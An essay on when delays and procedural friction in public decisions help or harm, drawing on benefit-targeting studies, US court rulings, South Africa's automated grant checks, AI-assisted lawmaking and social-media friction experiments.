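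Requiring a small effort to claim a benefit can help direct it to poorer people. Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and their co-authors tested such a requirement in 400 Indonesian villages that were joining a cash-transfer programme for the poor. In some villages, households had to travel to a registration site and apply before officials checked their assets. In others, officials enrolled households automatically using the same asset test. Recipients were poorer in the villages that required applications, with consumption about a fifth lower than in the villages with automatic enrolment.

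Making the journey to the site longer did not improve targeting further. The researchers' model suggests that most better-off households stayed away because they expected to fail the asset test, so even a short trip seemed pointless. Requiring effort therefore worked because applicants then faced an independent check. A queue without such a check would have had to be long enough to deter people who were sure of being paid.

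Effort can also deter the wrong people, because the burden of applying depends on more than lost wages. Someone who is ill, reads poorly or looks after children may need days for a form that others finish in an evening. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed some of the local offices that help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of recipients fell by 16 per cent.

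The gap between these figures shows that the people who gave up were more likely to qualify than applicants in general. Suppose that 100 people in an area used to apply and 40 succeeded. After the closure, 90 apply and about 34 succeed. Of the ten who no longer apply, about six would have qualified, compared with four in ten of the original applicants. The falls were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. Crowding at the remaining offices, which nobody had designed as a barrier, seemed to matter more than the longer journey.

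The two studies are compatible. A brief errand in Indonesia deterred people who had little chance of qualifying, while losing help with a complicated claim in the United States deterred many who would have qualified. Before adding or removing a step, an agency would have to find out how much effort the step takes for the people it most wants to reach, not only for the average claimant.

### Choosing the delay with a wider target

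Ohm and Frankle report that some economists deny such designs are inefficient, and see a delay that makes a market fairer as the efficient solution for a different welfare function. Ohm and Frankle still call the designs inefficient because a programmer comparing them with faster ones would see waste, and because success at the enhanced problem depends on human judgement. But they accept that people can sometimes turn such a judgement into a precise requirement. For example, an internet user who fears American surveillance can ask for a slower route that avoids servers in the United States, and software can check whether the data took it.

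The economists' point fits the cases above, because each delay affects something researchers can measure, such as trading costs, travel time, injuries or the number of needy people who receive help. An optimiser could therefore treat the length of the delay as a decision variable. It would set the wait at zero if its target were to minimise the time drivers spend on Braess's link, but would choose 25 minutes or close the link if the target were to minimise everyone's journey time. A delay meant to give people time to deliberate is harder to optimise, because they may change the target.

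## Time for deliberation, objection and appeal in public decisions

Many public procedures make officials wait before acting, for example by requiring a hearing before they stop a benefit or giving neighbours three weeks to comment on a proposed building. Officials can measure the value of this time by the errors it prevents, but people also use it to answer the case against them, work out what they want and stop officials from overreaching.

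### What speed changes

*Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) distinguishes four aspects of algorithmic speed. One is duration, which is how long a decision takes. Suppose someone posts a message that threatens to kill a friend, and later messages show that he was luring the friend to a surprise party. A filter that classifies the first message immediately will label it a threat. More computing power would not help, because the later messages do not exist yet.

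An act can be judged before or after it happens. A court punishes drunk drivers afterwards, while a breathalyser wired to the ignition stops them from starting the car. Prevention avoids the harm, but it also enforces badly written rules without exception.

Credit bureaus once updated a borrower's score about once a month and now adjust it constantly. More frequent checks on a curfew tag only make detection more precise, but more frequent judgements of someone's reliability penalise each slip immediately and leave less time to make up for it.

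Lived time is how the person being judged experiences the decision process. Susser acknowledges that this part is speculative, but argues that people need time to understand a decision before they can learn from it or challenge it.

Susser traces several effects to these changes. Speed can disrupt norms about time, which differ between institutions. Americans expect trials to be quick and lawmaking to be slow, so they may welcome software that sorts evidence for a trial but not software that hurries a bill. Speed can also change the balance between values. When Indiana automated its welfare enrolment, the contract measured how fast call centres responded but not whether they decided correctly, and staff closed cases too early. The benefits can also be shared unequally. Facebook gave celebrities and politicians a slower review by trained staff while software removed other people's posts, and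 some lenders remotely disable the cars of borrowers with poor credit as soon as they miss a payment.

Faster decisions can also move work to a later stage. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 claims. Officers spend two hours on each and get 50 wrong. Software needs six minutes of staff time per claim and gets 200 wrong. Each appeal takes ten hours and corrects the error.

| | Officers: hours worked | Officers: errors left | Software: hours worked | Software: errors left |
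|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a wrong decision appeals | 2,500 | 0 | 2,100 | 0 |
| One in five of them appeals | 2,100 | 40 | 500 | 160 |

The software saves 400 staff hours if everyone appeals and 1,600 if most people give up. An agency that counts only staff time therefore gains by making appeals difficult.

### Reasons for taking time

In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the US Supreme Court put an individual's right to a hearing ahead of speed. An unmarried father had lost his three children to the state when their mother died, because Illinois law presumed that unmarried fathers were unfit. Like Ofqual's exam grades, the presumption was a crude prediction about individuals based on their group. The Court held that Stanley was entitled to a hearing even if most unmarried fathers were unfit. It accepted that "procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized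 determination", but said that the Constitution "recognizes higher values than speed and efficiency".

Stanley's hearing could have caught an error about him, and it would also have let him contest what the state said. A second official who rechecked the file might have caught the error too, but without giving him that chance to respond.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a provision of federal law that allowed either house of Congress, acting alone, to cancel immigration officials' decisions to let someone stay in the United States. The House of Representatives had used it, without debate or a recorded vote, against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Court held that the Constitution checks Congress's power by requiring both houses to pass such a measure and present it to the president. It added that convenience and efficiency are not "the primary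 objectives—or the hallmarks—of democratic government".

Both rulings interpret one country's constitution, so they do not show what procedures a society ought to have. But the reasoning behind *Chadha* applies widely. When several bodies must agree, each can stop the others, and reaching agreement takes time. Susser cites the political theorist William Scheuerman, who argues that as social life speeds up, power moves from legislatures to the executive, which people expect to act fast. Congress authorised military force within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and presidents were still relying on that law two decades later.

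Another reason to decide slowly is that people may not yet know what they think. Parents in Boston, for instance, found out what they would not give up only when they saw a school schedule. Faster software can replace a clerk who checks for errors, but people still have to form their own views.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa pays about 8 million poor adults a Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about $23) a month. Under rules from April 2022, people could apply only online. Software then checked each applicant against government databases and against bank records of how much money had entered her account that month. If the two conflicted, the bank's figure was final.

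Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to buy school shoes for the sister's child. The income limit is R624, so the system refuses her. She can appeal, but only online and without new evidence. Her appeal therefore rests on the same deposit and fails, although a clerk could have settled the matter in minutes by reading a letter from her sister.

The two campaigning organisations that challenged the rules told the courts that the databases wrongly excluded 33 per cent of people and that 99 per cent of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). That failure rate would be reassuring if nearly all the first decisions were correct. If around a third were wrong, appeals did not correct the errors, unless the people wrongly refused seldom appealed. The size of the error is uncertain. University researchers reached a similar figure of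 35 per cent in 2021, but they inferred it from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs rather than counting individual cases.

The number of people the government approved for a social grant fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital process. But the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and the grant had been largely digital from the start, so the fall does not measure the effect of automation.

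In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the rules unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The court ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices, struck down the bank and database checks, and let people bring new evidence on appeal. It also limited "income" to money a person receives regularly, which would exclude the sister's R700. The government had already conceded that its appeal procedure was too narrow.

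The National Treasury defended the checks, arguing that any large benefit needs safeguards against fraud and waste, that no other method proves people's means as reliably, and that without bank checks the grant would in effect become universal. These are serious arguments in a country with a small tax base and heavy debts. They justify checking bank accounts, but not refusing to hear why a deposit arrived. The campaigners accused the department of using such barriers to stay within its budget. A government that can afford only 8 million grants could openly set a lower income limit instead of rejecting people partly by chance through an appeals system that ignores their explanations.

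The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. At the hearing, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). The Global Center on AI Governance also argued to the court that automated decisions without safeguards can be harmful and discriminatory, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). The court had not ruled by late November.

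### Disability budgets in Australia

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme gives disabled people individual budgets for their support. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that the scheme planned to have a computer program set each budget from a standard assessment. Staff would lose the power to adjust the result, and a tribunal could order a new assessment but not change the budget. Weisenberger (2026) argues in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* that taking people out of the process will damage lives.

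A standard method has an advantage, because planners who use their own judgement can give very different budgets to people with similar needs. The restriction on the tribunal is harder to defend. If an assessment does not cover night-time seizures, a woman who has them could win her appeal, repeat the same assessment and get the same budget.

### Faster officials and faster objectors in England

In English planning, software helps both officials and the public. The government's tool Extract turns old paper plans and maps into digital records in about three minutes each, compared with one to two hours by hand. This doesn't reduce the time for objections, because the law still gives neighbours at least 21 days to comment on an application.

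For £45, a private service called Objector scans a planning application for grounds to oppose it and writes the objection letter. Its founders had spent hundreds of hours fighting a proposal near their home, and wanted to help people who could not afford a consultant. But council officers have to assess the letters. If each one takes 15 minutes, 20 letters take five hours and 200 take 50 hours.

A council could use software to summarise letters objecting to a planning application. This might lose little, because planning decisions depend on the grounds of an objection, not on how many people repeat it. But councillors could once judge roughly how much a neighbour cared by the effort of writing a letter, and they can't do that when a letter takes a few minutes. A summary may also leave out the one unusual letter from someone who knows that a field floods.

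### Laws drafted by machine

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem" to help draft laws. The Tribune's *UAE Cabinet approves launch of first integrated regulatory intelligence ecosystem* reports that the system is meant to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent, and the country's General Secretariat of the Cabinet (2025) expects to shorten the process from months to weeks. The system would simulate a law's effects before the government issues it and then monitor the results.

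So far this is a plan. In UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the minister in charge described the system in January as under development, and Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) gave the same account in November. Officials have also promised limits. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* reports that a government white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law". According to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026), a decree-law issued in December 2026 requires human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations and does not let AI take over the authorities' powers.

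Human review offers less protection as the number of draft laws grows. If staff need 70 per cent less time to draft each law, they can draft 3.3 times as many. A committee with 1,000 hours a year for review could spend 20 hours on each of 50 laws, but only six on each of 167.

The loss to residents is less clear. The Emirates' Federal National Council can debate bills but cannot block them, so residents had no veto even when drafting was slow. Slow drafting did give them and their employers more time to learn the rules, which a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects to change more often.

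ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, which could produce a first version within minutes. American law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones. Faster drafting does not remove that requirement, but the government has also tried to avoid it. In an April 2025 memorandum, the president told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful without inviting comments, where an exception for "good cause" allowed it. The people affected could then object only by going to court after the repeal, which takes more time and money than commenting beforehand.

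Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* points out that other countries already use AI to write legislation. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors could still read, amend and reject the text, so not knowing its origin only deprived them of a reason to read it more carefully.

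### Friction on social media

Social media companies have tested on a large scale whether a pause makes people think. In *The case against efficiency*, Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) review research and industry experiments on friction, which is design meant to slow users down. They argue that friction can reduce polarisation, disinformation and abuse without censorship, and propose further experiments on how it changes the behaviour of whole networks.

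A brief pause can have only a modest effect. In a randomised experiment on Twitter, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues found in 2022 that users who were asked to reconsider offensive posts went on to write 6 per cent fewer of them than other users. Before the American election of 2020, Twitter encouraged people to add a comment when they shared a post. Sharing fell by about 20 per cent, but many of the added comments showed little thought. By the company's count, 45 per cent of them were a single word of agreement.

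Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should reduce the friction of getting information, for example by translating a debate or summarising thousands of contributions. But it should not shorten deliberation itself, because people need time to understand other views and revise their own. They also argue against giving language models a direct role in formal democratic decisions.

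A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members, and public hearings favour people with time and confidence. The translated summaries that Enríquez and colleagues propose could bring in a shift worker who would otherwise be absent. But informing people is hard to separate from deliberation, because whoever summarises 5,000 comments decides which ones matter. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views. Readers could check for this if the summary linked each claim to the original comments and listed those that fitted no group.

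### The case against delay

The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American lawyers overrate procedure by assuming that more hearings, reviews and lawsuits make government legitimate and protect it from powerful industries. People also judge a government by whether it gets things done, he argued, and complicated procedures help whoever can pay to use them. Each new step also favours the status quo because it gives opponents another chance to stop a change, while people harmed by inaction usually have no hearing at which to complain.

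Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning meetings about new housing in Massachusetts and found that speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male and homeowners. Most speakers opposed the new homes. The people who would have lived in those homes often did not live in the town yet, so they had little chance to speak.

Slow procedures can also hold up projects that protect the environment. Between 2010 and 2018, American agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete an environmental impact statement. Final federal approval for SunZia, a power line that carries wind energy from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years. The Supreme Court had defended slow procedures in *Stanley* and *Chadha*, but in 2025 it told judges to defer more to agencies in environmental reviews. It said the purpose of the law requiring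 these reviews was "to inform agency decisionmaking, not to paralyze it".

Courts can also be slow to help the people they protect. The South African case began in July 2023, and someone wrongly refused the grant every month since then had lost about R15,000 by November 2026. The case has also delayed a permanent replacement for the grant, because the Treasury insisted that the social development department wait for the ruling (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the present grant to March 2028, but that does not help people whom the grant's rules wrongly exclude.

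Bagley's argument is most convincing for procedures that let well-funded groups reopen a general policy many times. It gives much less reason to deny a poor claimant a single chance to explain a bank deposit. Abolishing that chance would save the state little time. The campaigners sued, which was slower, partly because the quick remedy did not work.

### Deciding which delays to keep

Before keeping or cutting a delay, officials can ask what it lets people do, who is worse off because of it, and whether a faster procedure would allow the same. A three-week comment period lets neighbours report what planners have missed, but leaving an application unopened for three weeks gives nobody a chance to contribute.

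People need not lose income while they wait for a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before they stopped a recipient's welfare payments, so she kept her income in the meantime. South Africa could similarly pay people while it considers their appeals. Suppose each appeal takes three months and one appellant in three is entitled to the grant. For every three appellants, the state would pay R1,110 to the one who qualifies and a total of R2,220 to the two who don't. Even if the money did those two no good, the policy would raise total welfare as long as a rand counted more than three times as much for the eligible claimant as for a taxpayer. But it would also encourage people with hopeless cases to appeal, which could lengthen the queue.

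Officials can often speed up a procedure without defeating its purpose. In 2025 the British government decided to reduce how many times opponents of major infrastructure projects can seek permission for a court challenge. They previously had three attempts, and a judge could now limit a case with no merit to one, while serious objectors still get a hearing. Conversely, a parliament that drafts bills with AI could set a minimum period between publishing a bill and voting on it, so that faster drafting does not reduce the time for reading.

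The home-care council could fill its 100 places overnight and send a nurse to check the list during the first month. Nobody on the list would wait for help, and applicants could still object. But the nurse might have to take visits away from people who had come to rely on them, so the council would need to tell everyone that the first list was provisional.

### Whether a fair process can be a target

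An optimiser could weigh a hearing by its results. The US Supreme Court took a step in this direction in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where it asked how much the decision matters to the person, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. As a formula, a hearing is worth holding if

fall in the chance of error × harm from an error > cost of the hearing

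If an agency holds hearings only when they save more than they cost, applicants can lose the right to be heard as its predictions improve. Suppose a wrong refusal costs an applicant £2,000 and a hearing costs £150. If hearings cut the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent, each is worth £200 and the agency would hold them. If better software reduces the error rate to 4 per cent and hearings cut it only to 3, each is worth £20 and the agency would stop holding them.

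The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in the year of the ruling that the Court's approach neglected dignity. Laurence Tribe later argued that consulting someone about what will happen to her is part of treating her as a person. People seem to value being heard for more than its influence on the decision, which counts against a possible objection that a hearing which never changes a decision only wastes everyone's time. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment in which some students commented on a work target before the experimenter set it, some commented afterwards, and some had no say. Those who commented afterwards, too late to change the target, judged the procedure fairer than those with no say did, but less fair than those who commented beforehand did.

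A designer could therefore add people's sense of fair treatment to the target and measure it with a survey. The same experiment shows how this might go wrong. An agency could raise its score by deciding first and listening afterwards, which takes fewer resources than letting anyone change the result. If the agency instead aimed for a certain share of successful appeals, it could reach that share by making more mistakes in its initial decisions.

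A constraint avoids part of this problem. The agency could require that nobody be refused until an official with the power to change the decision has heard them. The agency could then no longer skip hearings to save time, but officials might still treat them as a formality and finish in three minutes. Someone would have to watch some of the hearings and judge whether the officials listened.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes cases where even a perfect measure of results would leave something out. The correct result of a criminal trial, convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent, does not depend on the trial itself, so in principle one could score different kinds of trial by how often they reach it. In a fair lottery, however, only the draw makes someone the right winner. If an official skipped the draw and gave the prize to someone who might well have won, the result would look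 the same but would not be fair.

Checking whether a claimant earned less than R624 is like the trial, so replacing the hearing with a faster, equally accurate method would lose only the hearing's value in itself. Choosing between a bus and a day centre, when both are defensible, is partly like the lottery. If residents had time to argue and then voted for the bus, their decision is a reason to provide it. If a model correctly predicted their vote instead, it would output the same option, but the residents would not have chosen it.
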